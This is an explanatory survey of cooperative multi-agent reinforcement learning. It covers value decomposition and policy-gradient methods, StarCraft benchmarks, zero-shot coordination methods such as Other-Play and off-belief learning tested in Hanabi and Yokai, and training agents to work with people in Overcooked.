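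QPLEX builds the IGM condition into the network. Let an agent's advantage for an action be its value minus the value of the agent's best action, so that it is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. QPLEX computes the team's value as

Q = V + λ₁ · advantage₁ + λ₂ · advantage₂ + …

where the multipliers λ are always positive but can depend on the whole joint action. The total is highest when every advantage is 0. This is flexible enough to represent the three-action game exactly. Let the advantage of B and C be −1 and V be 8. A multiplier of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12 when only one agent plays A, and multipliers of 4 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0 when neither does.

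Wang and colleagues proved that learning converges to the optimal values if the method can represent every function that meets the IGM condition, fits its training targets exactly and has data on all joint actions. They assumed that each agent's observation reveals the state, so the result does not cover problems like Dec-Tiger. Methods that sum the agents' values, such as VDN, have no such guarantee. In a two-state example with random data, VDN's values grew without limit when the discount factor was above 0.8.

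Recent play is better training data for VDN. If Ben plays A with probability p, Ann's average payoff is 20p − 12 for A and −12p for B, so the sum is higher for A when p is above 3/8. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that, with little enough exploration, VDN has a stable solution that gives the optimal policy, but VDN is guaranteed to reach it only if it starts nearby.

A network that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them. QPLEX also failed Rashid and colleagues' predator task, even though it has none of QMIX's restrictions on the joint values it can represent.

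### Adjusting the policies directly

Policy-gradient methods train a network that outputs a probability for each action, and raise the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. In a team, the difficulty is to judge what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses a central network to estimate this. Ann's credit for an action is

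Q(s, a) − Σ π(x) · Q(s, x, the others' actions), summed over Ann's actions x

where π(x) is the probability that she takes action x. The second term is the counterfactual baseline, which is what the team would expect if Ann acted according to her policy and everyone else did exactly what they did.

Suppose both agents choose at random in the three-action game and both play B, for a payoff of 0. Given that Ben played B, Ann's baseline is (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4, so her credit is 0 − (−4) = +4. If Ben had played A, her credit for playing B would have been −12 − (−5.3) = −6.7. Averaged over Ben's actions, Ann's credit is +0.4 for B and −0.9 for A, so she still learns to avoid A.

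The baseline does not depend on the action Ann chose, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning. Under standard conditions, COMA is therefore guaranteed, like other policy gradient methods, to converge to a point where small changes to the policies no longer help.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20 per cent, in one update. In the independent version, IPPO, each agent estimates values from its own observations. The multi-agent version, MAPPO, estimates values using information from the whole team during training. Neither version guarantees that an update will improve the team's reward, because all the agents change their policies at the same time.

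The phone game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben each redial with probability 0.4, so the call resumes 48 per cent of the time. Since the other person usually waits, each would do better by redialling more. If both raise the probability to 0.7, the call resumes only 42 per cent of the time. If only Ann does, it resumes 54 per cent of the time. Ben should then respond by redialling less, and if he drops to 0.1, the call resumes 66 per cent of the time.

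HAPPO, which Jakub Kuba and colleagues introduced in 2021, updates the agents one after another in this way. This works because the team's advantage from a joint action is exactly the sum of Ann's advantage, Ben's advantage given what Ann does, and so on for the remaining agents. If every term is positive, the team gains. In the idealised version of the method, with exact values and carefully limited updates, the team's expected reward never falls and the policies approach a Nash equilibrium. HAPPO itself uses PPO's clipping as an approximation, so this guarantee does not strictly apply to it. The equilibrium may also be poor. In the three-action game, agents who start at random can settle on B or C and get 0 instead of 8.

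### When all agents share one policy

HAPPO needs a separate policy for each agent, but most StarCraft teams share one network. This lets every agent's experience help train all of them. Sunehag and colleagues found that sharing also prevented the lazy agent problem in a hard version of their pick-up task, though it hurt performance in a task where one agent's rewards were ten times larger than the other's.

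*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies what such training can reach in common-payoff games where the players are interchangeable and all use the same strategy. It shows that if no small change to the shared strategy raises the payoff, no single player can gain by switching to any other strategy, however different.

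The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could gain by switching to action x, and let every player shift a small probability, δ, to x. With two players and δ = 0.01, exactly one switches in 1.98 per cent of cases and both switch in 0.01 per cent. By assumption, a switch by one player raises the expected payoff, and for small enough δ the cases with several switches are too rare to cancel the gain. The shared strategy is therefore not a local optimum, which contradicts the premise.

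The coin-tossing equilibrium in the phone game is an example, since it is the best strategy that both people can share. A team that has finished training a shared policy can therefore do better only by retraining at least two agents.

The theorem does not guarantee stability when several agents change their strategies together. If Ann redials with probability 0.51 and Ben with 0.49, the call resumes slightly more than half the time, and each does best to move further from 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from certain degenerate games, a local optimum in shared strategies is stable under small joint changes only if it involves no randomness. In their tests on games with random payoffs, the best shared strategy was random, and so unstable, in 36 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the game. It was never random in games where the highest payoff came from everyone choosing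 the same action.

The result also requires that agents can slightly raise the probability of any single action, which some common policies for continuous actions cannot do. A shared strategy may perform far worse than the best the team could achieve with different roles. SMAC agents are not limited to a shared strategy, because each receives its own number as an input. One shared network can then represent a convention such as "agent 1 redials and agent 2 waits".

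### What the StarCraft results measured

In the first comparison in 2019, QMIX had the highest win rate averaged over the 14 scenarios. It won over 95 per cent of battles in all five easy scenarios, while COMA and independent Q-learners did badly in four of them. Only QMIX made real progress on any of the five hardest scenarios, and it did so on two. But independent Q-learners easily won a battle between two armies of 24, where every other method struggled. Samvelyan and colleagues thought COMA did badly partly because it learns only from current play, whereas the Q-learning methods reuse old battles.

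By 2022, several methods won nearly every battle in most scenarios, including independent learners that never used the full map in training. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, suspected that the scenarios were too predictable, because the units in each one always started in the same places and the enemy followed a script. To test this, they trained agents that could see only the time step and their own ID number, and so could only play back a fixed sequence of actions.

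On several maps, these agents did as well as agents with normal vision. On others, including 27 marines against 30, they did worse but still won often. They failed to learn a good policy on only four maps. A separate test measured how well QMIX's values could be predicted from the time step alone. The typical error was below 12 per cent of the average value on all but one of the maps tested.

The SMAC results are therefore weak evidence that a method can coordinate agents with private information. If nothing unexpected happens, a team can agree on a plan during training and follow it without observing anything. The agents still have to find a good joint plan among a huge number, so the results are some evidence that a method can learn to fit actions together.

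SMACv2 randomizes unit types and starting positions for each battle, and gives each type its true sight and attack range. Agents that saw only the time step could not learn a good policy on any map. The other methods won roughly half their battles against armies of equal size, and very few when 20 units faced 23. QMIX generally did best, though MAPPO was still improving on some maps when training stopped. QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so MAPPO's use of the full state to estimate values brought little benefit here.

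An optional extension makes private information matter more by letting only the first agent to spot an enemy see it afterwards. The others have to infer where the enemy is, for example from what their teammate does. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving several of these battles when every agent could see the enemies, but did poorly when only the first could. Giving each of the others a 50 per cent chance of seeing an enemy barely helped.

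Researchers still use both SMAC and SMACv2. *DLM* (2026), which trains language models on recorded team play to make decisions, uses them as its main tests, and *Escaping Local Views* (2026) uses them alongside a food-gathering task. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its agents in five-against-five SMACv2 battles.

Newer variants change other parts of the problem. According to *MARPO* (2025), the original benchmark's limited range of opponents often leads agents to overfit, and SMAC-Hard addresses this with enemies that switch between several scripts. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related version together with SMAC-Comm, whose battles depend on communication. In one SMAC-Comm battle, a flying scout and ten units that explode on contact face a single enemy.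 *HLSMAC* (2025) focuses on high-level strategy instead of the control of individual units.

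## Partners trained apart: the lever game and Hanabi

StarCraft agents fight alongside the teammates they trained with, so they can settle during training who does what. Agents from different designers have not trained together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the difficulty with a game of ten levers. Ann and Ben each pull one and get its payoff only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Ann and Ben have never met and have no shared names for the levers.

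If both players aim for a lever that pays 1, neither knows which of the nine the other will choose. They match with probability 1/9, so they can expect about 0.11. Only one lever pays 0.9, so both can choose it and get 0.9 every time. Choosing it is worthwhile as long as it pays more than 0.11. If all ten levers paid 1, the players could expect only 0.1, so strangers do much better when one lever pays slightly less.

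The ideas that worked in Hi-Lo do not help here. A team reasoner who ranks the joint actions finds nine tied for first and the 0.9 lever tenth. A level-1 player, who expects a random partner, values each of the nine levers at 0.1 and the 0.9 lever at 0.09, so they pick one of the nine. Ann has to rank the plans that she and Ben could both carry out without agreeing on anything first.

Agents that train together move away from the 0.9 lever because each of the other levers does slightly better against a partner who is still exploring, and a pair that settles on one of them gets 1 instead of 0.9. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained in the usual way reached 1 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

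### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play means training an agent with a copy of itself or with a fixed partner that learns alongside it. A pair's self-play score is its expected reward, J, when the two agents that trained together play each other. To get a cross-play score, researchers train two pairs separately and swap their members. If one run produces agents A₁ and A₂ and another produces B₁ and B₂, the cross-play score is

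½ · [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

In the lever game, pairs trained in self-play score 1 with their own partners and about 0.11 in cross-play, averaged over many runs.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a learning algorithm that does well in cross-play. Several designers agree on the algorithm beforehand but train their agents separately. The agents then play together once, without time to adapt to each other. Hu and colleagues motivate the problem with self-driving cars from different manufacturers that meet in unfamiliar traffic. The agents also cannot use the outside associations that make Grand Central Station a focal point for people.

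In a related problem, ad hoc teamwork, an agent must fit in with whatever teammates it gets. The distinction affects what the agent should do. If Ben comes from a population of agents trained in self-play, he always pulls one of the nine levers, and Ann can do no better than guess which, for an expected payoff of 0.11. If Ben's designer has also prepared him to meet strangers, both can get 0.9.

### Other-Play

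Hu and colleagues' solution relies on the symmetries of a problem. A symmetry relabels the states, observations and actions without changing any of the probabilities or rewards. The lever game has 362,880 symmetries, one for each ordering of the nine equal levers, and none of them moves the 0.9 lever.

If φ is a symmetry and π is a policy, φ(π) is the relabelled policy. For example, "pull lever 3" may become "pull lever 7". Both versions earn the same in self-play, so a learning algorithm has no reason to prefer one, and separate runs may end with different ones. Self-play looks for the policies that maximise J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

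the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

so Ann has to do well with a partner who plays the same kind of strategy but may have different labels. The policy "both pull lever 3" now scores 1/9, because after a random relabelling Ben may pull any of the nine. "Both pull the 0.9 lever" still scores 0.9.

This objective describes the situation of two designers who share no labels. Relabelling both agents in the same way never changes their score, so for any symmetry ψ

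J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = J(ψ(π₁), ψ(φ(π₂)))

If φ and ψ are random, the two relabellings on the right are independent, and each is equally likely to be any symmetry. The Other-Play score is therefore the average score when each agent independently relabels the game at random. It is also easy to train for, because an ordinary self-play algorithm can be used once each agent is given its own random relabelling at the start of every training game.

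Hu and colleagues claim that Other-Play is the best learning rule designers could share. They argue that, without labels, a rule must be equally likely to produce a policy and any relabelled version of it, so it can never exceed the highest Other-Play score. If one designer uses Other-Play, the other does best to use it too.

### Ties that Other-Play leaves

The argument requires all policies with the highest Other-Play score to be compatible. Johannes Treutlein and three colleagues showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that they may not be. In their counterexample, Ann and Ben choose between two levers twice, and see each other's first choice before the second round. Each match scores 1 and each mismatch scores −1.

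The first round is a coin toss, worth 0 on average. The second works as in Crawford and Haller's repeated matching game. After a mismatch, the players can only toss again, but after a match they can guarantee another, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either way, the game is worth ½.

Repeating and switching score equally under Other-Play, and Treutlein and colleagues found that separate training runs produced each policy about equally often. When a repeater meets a switcher, they mismatch in the second round every time they matched in the first, so their expected score is −½. If half of all designers end up with each policy, the average cross-play score is 0.

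Treutlein and colleagues repaired this by having each designer train several policies, score each with a function that all the designers share, and keep the highest scorer. Their function was a neural network with fixed random weights. When designers could choose from up to 32 policies, cross-play scores came close to the theoretical best. They also proved that this version of Other-Play is optimal when designers share no labels.

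They nevertheless considered it unsatisfactory, because sharing an arbitrary function is the kind of prior agreement that zero-shot coordination is supposed to do without. In a further example, Other-Play required one particular agent to switch levers after a failed first round. The choice of agent seemed arbitrary, and a tie-breaking rule could not help because the more sensible policy, in which both agents toss coins again, had a lower Other-Play score. They proposed that designers share only high-level ideas for an algorithm, not random seeds, parameters or code. They admitted that the line between a high-level idea and an implementation detail is unclear.

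Removing arbitrary conventions sometimes leaves an agent with no basis for choosing. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents must privately choose the same one of five equivalent cards. Other-Play stops them from learning "always pick green" but favours no card, so they match one time in five. The paper's method also shows each agent where its partner's visual attention is, much as people follow each other's gaze, and trains both to focus on relevant objects. It had the highest cross-play score in all three test games, but it would work with a stranger only if the stranger's attention were visible.

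### Hanabi

Most tests of these ideas use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team builds one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and has three options on each turn:

- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card is not the next one for its pile;
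- discard a card, which earns back a hint token;
- spend one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number.

The score is the number of cards played successfully, so the maximum is 25. Under the usual rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0.

Hints are scarce, so good teams read more into them than their literal content. If Ann and Ben have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this". Agents trained in self-play invent such conventions, but the conventions differ between training runs. Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted a certain colour to ask its partner to discard the first card, but a partner from another run took the hint to mean "play the second card".

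The colours in Hanabi can be relabelled in 120 ways without changing the game, but the numbers cannot be relabelled because their order matters. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to an existing method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). They also tried an extra training task in which an agent predicts whether its own cards are playable. The table gives average scores for twelve agents per method, from three runs of each of four network designs.

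| Training method | With own partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. In cross-play, card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone, probably because it encourages agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints. Other-Play rules out only conventions that treat some colours differently from others. One agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same however the colours are relabelled. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that ties between conventions that Other-Play cannot rule out, rather than imperfect training, explain much of the gap between 23.93 and 15.32.

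### Twenty people from a board game club

Hu and colleagues then tested their best Other-Play agent and a strong self-play agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each member played one game with each agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent.

People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. Teams lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent.

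The averages include the points that teams had scored before they lost their last life. Under the usual rules those games would count as 0, and the averages would be at most 13.75 and 3.75, reached only if every surviving team scored the maximum of 25. The comparison still clearly favours Other-Play, but its partners lost all their lives in nearly half their games.

The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. It played poorly with humans, which suggests that a high cross-play score between runs of one algorithm is weak evidence that an agent will play well with them.

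### Off-belief learning

Other-Play needs a list of the symmetries, and it still allows conventions that don't break any of them. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) says the method in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) can learn the symmetries only approximately and may miss some.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, took a different approach, which controls how agents interpret one another's past actions. It works as follows:

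1. Choose a starting policy π₀ that everyone knows, such as acting at random.
2. For each history that an agent could face, calculate how likely each true situation would be if everybody had followed π₀ so far.
3. Work out the value of each action, using those probabilities and assuming that everybody will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on.
4. Let π₁ choose each action with probability proportional to e^(value/T), where T is a small temperature.

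The calculation works backwards from the end of the game, so the later parts of π₁ are known before the earlier parts are computed, and each step has only one answer. Designers who start from the same π₀ and T and compute exactly therefore get the same π₁, so their agents play as well with one another as with copies of themselves.

If π₀ is random, past actions give no information about what the partner knows, leaving only literal information. Suppose Ben opens the game by telling Ann that one of her cards is green, and Ann sees no green cards in his hand. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so she gives the card a 0.3 probability of being playable. The new policy still gives useful hints because it is trained on the assumption that the partner will act sensibly on them later. A level-1 player in a cognitive hierarchy expects its partner to act randomly in the future too, so it has little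 reason to hint.

Designers can then repeat the procedure with π₁ as the starting policy. Ann now assumes that Ben hints the way a sensible player would. If such a player would give the green hint four times as often when the card is playable, her probability rises from 0.3 to

(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7) = 0.63

This lets the agents read more into each other's actions one level at a time, and every designer reads in the same things.

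Hanabi has too many histories for an exact calculation, so a neural network trained on games played by π₀ learns to guess an agent's hidden hand. During training, the agent draws a hand from these guesses, simulates its own action and its partner's reply, and learns from the simulated outcome. The table gives two-player scores, and its last column is for games with an agent trained to imitate human players.

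| Method | With own partner | With partners from other runs | With the imitation of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Level-k reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 in self-play without any conventions, so all the inferences that later levels add raise the score by only about three points. It knows both the colour and number of more than 60 per cent of the cards it plays. Even level 1 scores much higher than Other-Play when each is paired with the human imitator.

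The network that guesses the hidden hand is a weak point of the method. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Off-Team Learning* that this network is applied to situations unlike those it trained on, because π₁ does not play like π₀. Forkel and colleagues report a cross-play score of 24.30 for the corrected version from *Off-Team Learning*.

The guarantee of a single answer also holds only if players take turns. If Ann and Ben act at the same moment, there are no earlier actions to interpret, and the method is the same as self-play. Designers can get around this by treating one player as acting first, with the other unable to see the choice, but this does not help much in the lever game. Suppose Ann is first. Ben assumes that she chose at random, so he picks among the nine equal levers, as a level-1 player would. Ann expects this and does the same. Every run produces this policy, which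 earns 0.11 on average.

### Adding randomness until every run agrees

Forkel and colleagues found a simpler way to make separate runs agree, using a setting that most training algorithms already have. Entropy measures how random a policy is. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Policy-gradient methods usually add a small bonus, α times the entropy, to keep agents exploring.

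Their main example has one best outcome for each of two incompatible conventions and a safe third action:

| | Ben plays a | Ben plays b | Ben plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays a** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Ann plays b** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Ann plays c** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a small entropy bonus, each run settles on a or b and scores 2 in self-play. Agents from different runs get 2 if they learned the same convention and −2 if they did not, so they average 0. With a large enough bonus, agents have to use a and b equally often. If Ben plays each with probability p, then a and b are both worth 1 − 2p to Ann and c is worth 1, so c becomes the most likely action.

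Solving the example gives a threshold of about α = 1.1, within Forkel and colleagues' estimated range of 1.0 to 1.2. At the threshold, an agent plays c 45 per cent of the time and a and b 27 per cent each, for an average payoff of only 0.7. Forkel and colleagues therefore drop the randomness after training and have agents always take the most likely action. Agents from every run then play c and get 1 with any partner.

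They prove that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, training reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, because entropy alone has a single peak, at random play, and a relatively small reward shifts that peak without splitting it. The policy treats symmetric options alike, because relabelling them must leave the only solution unchanged.

The theorem applies to policies stored in tables and trained by exact, continuous updates. An earlier version also covered the noisy, step-by-step updates that algorithms make in practice, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding an error in the proof. They still expect it to be true. If the bonus also rewards randomness in later rounds, increasing it can strengthen the incentive to break a symmetry, because one convention may lead to rounds with more options.

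The recipe worked very well in Hanabi. The table compares independent PPO with its usual small bonus (α = 0.01) and with a larger one (0.05, or 0.08 for five players). Each cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

| Players | Small bonus | Larger bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 |
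| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 |

The two-player cross-play score is slightly above the best that off-belief learning had achieved. A two-player run also took much less computing, at over 40 hours on one graphics processor compared with over 240 for six levels of off-belief learning.

But the result depends on another setting that controls how far agents rely on a learned estimate of future rewards. With α = 0.05, the two-player cross-play score was 24.48 at the best value of this setting, and 16.18 and 7.94 at two lower values. Forkel and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimate can themselves push a run towards one convention.

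In the cooking game Overcooked, cross-play scores could keep improving as the bonus rose to 0.5, whereas earlier work had used at most 0.1. In Yokai, a cooperative memory card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only when the bonus was so large that agents could no longer learn to play.

Forkel and colleagues also give small games in which the recipe provably misses the best symmetric policy. In one, matching on a or b scores 3, matching on c scores 2 and any mismatch scores 0. Very random agents value a and b more than c, because all three match one time in three but a and b score more. After training, the agents choose between a and b at random and average 1.5, although they would score 2 if both played c. A similar failure occurs in Cat and Dog, a small signalling game, when the penalty for sharing information is high, because an agent will not accept the penalty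 if its partner acts too randomly to use the information.

The lever game has the same structure. Above the threshold, agents give the nine equal levers slightly more probability than the odd one, so after training they choose among the nine and get 0.11 on average. Entropy regularisation and off-belief learning make separate runs agree, but of the three methods only Other-Play leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever.

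### Different code for the same algorithm

Most of these cross-play scores come from one program run with different random seeds, while real designers would each write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai that differed in details such as network type, learning-rate schedule and weight initialization, and trained eight runs of each. They discarded the eleven that did badly even in self-play.

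Among the remaining agents, those from the same version scored 4.89 in cross-play (95 per cent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and those from different versions scored 4.85. The usual test, which pairs agents from the same version, therefore seems a reasonable substitute for the stricter test across versions, at least for Other-Play in this game. However, one team made all the versions, so they probably differ less than versions made by separate designers would. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other games or for off-belief learning.

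### Partners that play like people

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built human-like partners for Hanabi. They trained agents to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Pairs of agents trained by imitation alone lost all their lives in 11 to 18 per cent of games. The team then trained the agents further by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the imitated style, which cut this to 0.1 per cent or less. The finished agents still predicted a human's next move correctly 63 per cent of the time.

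Other researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games against these partners, but cannot download them and train against them. They receive only 3,079 human games to learn from. Here a team that loses all its lives scores 0. The first two-player results were:

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like partners with each other | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
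| Best response to an imitation of the public human games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Best response to a varied population of agents | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Independent PPO in self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation of the public human games | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning came within two points of the human-like partners without using any human games. Other-Play had a median of 19 but a much lower mean, which means that many of its games went well and many others went very badly. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that chose each move from a written description of the game, played only 100 games. With three players, it scored 14.62, the best of the methods limited to the public games, though Dizdarević and colleagues did not test off-belief learning in that setting.

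All the human games followed the H-group conventions, a collection of strategies that players on the website learn and combine. The results therefore measure how well an agent coordinates with one experienced community. Members of a board game club might play quite differently.

Mixed teams of language models do not seem to break down the way self-play agents do. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini 11.3 when each played with its own copies, and that teams combining the two tended to score in between. But *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that models choosing their own moves in a smaller version of Hanabi scored well below the 7.7 that high-entropy training achieves.

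### Programs written by coding agents

Language models do much better when they write a program that plays the game. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave models the rules of a game and tools for running code, and asked for a program that would coordinate with independently written partners. Each model could test a draft only against copies of that draft. It had no internet access and could not read the simulator's source code. Each of six runs started from scratch. The table gives scores for Yokai with nine cards and perfect memory, the version where the high entropy bonus had failed.

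| Method | With own partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |

When the agents also had to remember the cards, Other-Play scored 0 and GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 6.5 in cross-play. Pairs of people averaged 5.7, but over only 25 games. Programs written by different models also worked well together. The models probably learned from similar text and so tend to use similar conventions, which would give them something like the shared associations that Other-Play's designers excluded. Some of the programs also form conventions with their partner during the game.

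Chirra and colleagues point out that human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before they start, which the usual definition of zero-shot coordination leaves out. They gave the coding agents a written description of the basic H-group conventions. When paired with a bot that players had built to follow the same conventions, the resulting programs did better than earlier zero-shot methods, but they did worse than the best of those methods in self-play and cross-play. The team then trained a neural network by self-play, rewarding it for choosing the same moves as the program. This network roughly matched the best earlier methods in self-play and cross-play, and had the highest scores with both the players' bot and the human-like partners from Dizdarević and colleagues.

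## People as partners: the cooking game Overcooked

In Overcooked, a cooperative video game about running a restaurant kitchen, both players see everything, unlike in Hanabi. The hard part is dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the game to test trained agents on how well they cooperate with people.

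Two cooks move around a small grid. To make a soup they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns the pair 20 points. At each step a cook can move one square, stand still, or use whatever it is facing. The five original kitchens pose different problems:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate side, closer to some stations than others, so each should do the jobs that are quick from there.
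- Coordination Ring is a corridor around a central counter. The cooks block each other unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise.
- Forced Coordination puts the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving counter on the other, so neither cook can make a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop, where passing onions across the middle counter is faster than carrying them round.

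### Training against a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to work less well in cooperative games than in competitive ones. An agent that planned for a perfect opponent does better than planned if the opponent blunders, but a partner's blunder lowers the score for both partners. In their example, an agent takes a route worth 8 with a perfect partner and gets 1 because the partner turns the wrong way.

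The researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split them into two sets. They trained a network on each set to predict a person's next action, a technique called behaviour cloning. One network served as the agent's training partner, and the other stood in for people in tests. The agent began in self-play and switched gradually to the human model, because agents trained with a competent model from the start often let it do all the cooking.

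Agents trained this way scored far higher with the stand-in than agents trained in self-play or in a population of three that learned together. A planner that recomputed a near-optimal joint plan after every step also did badly with the stand-in, partly because it planned as if its partner would move as efficiently as it did. A planner given an exact model of the stand-in did well, but one given the other human model often got stuck in a loop, so planning with a slightly wrong model can be worse than using no model.

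Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played all five kitchens, for 400 steps at a time, with one type of agent. The agents trained on the human model scored higher than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population-trained ones (p < 0.01). The advantage was smaller than with the stand-in, probably because people learn to work around an agent's habits. The researchers excluded 41 games that were incomplete or in which people mostly provoked the agent, for example by getting in its way. When they included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

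In Coordination Ring, self-play agents stuck to one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Agents trained on the human model stuck to the shorter route when fetching a soup, but tended to follow the person's direction when carrying onions.

### Training against a varied population

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, wanted to avoid the cost of recording people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

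1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, changing only the random seed.
2. Save three versions of each: the untrained one, one that reaches half its final score, and the finished one.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn at random from them.

Agents trained from different seeds have different habits, and their earlier versions play like beginners. Because these partners never change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

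In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents and earned ten cents for every soup they delivered. They delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any rival, including an agent trained on a model of human play (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred it, though their preference over the human-model agent was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The human-model agent was probably weaker than it could have been, because its model of human play was built from half of just five recorded games per kitchen.

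With a stand-in for human players, the agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game when the population included beginners and 4.7 when it contained only finished agents. The number of seeds mattered less, since the team delivered 8.4 soups with four seeds, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

A population trained on the game's score can still leave out things that people do. In a version of the game with tomatoes, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and carries only tomatoes to the pot. The Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. The paper's remedy is to include partners with such preferences in the population, even if they score lower. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead builds a population whose members follow deliberately different conventions.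 In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, its agent was the only one of four to beat the average score that people achieve with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

### Following a partner and breaking a tie

Training against a population does not solve the left-or-right problem if the agents play only once. As in the lever game, the new agent can only guess which choice its partner has settled on.

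A cook in Coordination Ring gets more than one chance to match its partner. If it sets off counterclockwise and its partner goes clockwise, it can turn round and lose only a few steps. Suppose Ann plays left-or-right ten times with a frozen partner who always goes to the same side. She guesses in the first round and then goes wherever her partner went, so she matches in 9.5 rounds on average.

This works only if the partner keeps making the same choice. If Ben learned the same rule, a mismatch in the first round leaves them swapping sides for the rest of the game, so they match in five rounds out of ten on average. Players who toss a coin until they match, then repeat that choice, match in about nine, both with a frozen partner and with each other. Compared with coin-tossing, training against frozen partners gains half a round with partners who never adapt and loses four with partners who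 adapt in the same way. People fall somewhere between these two kinds of partner.

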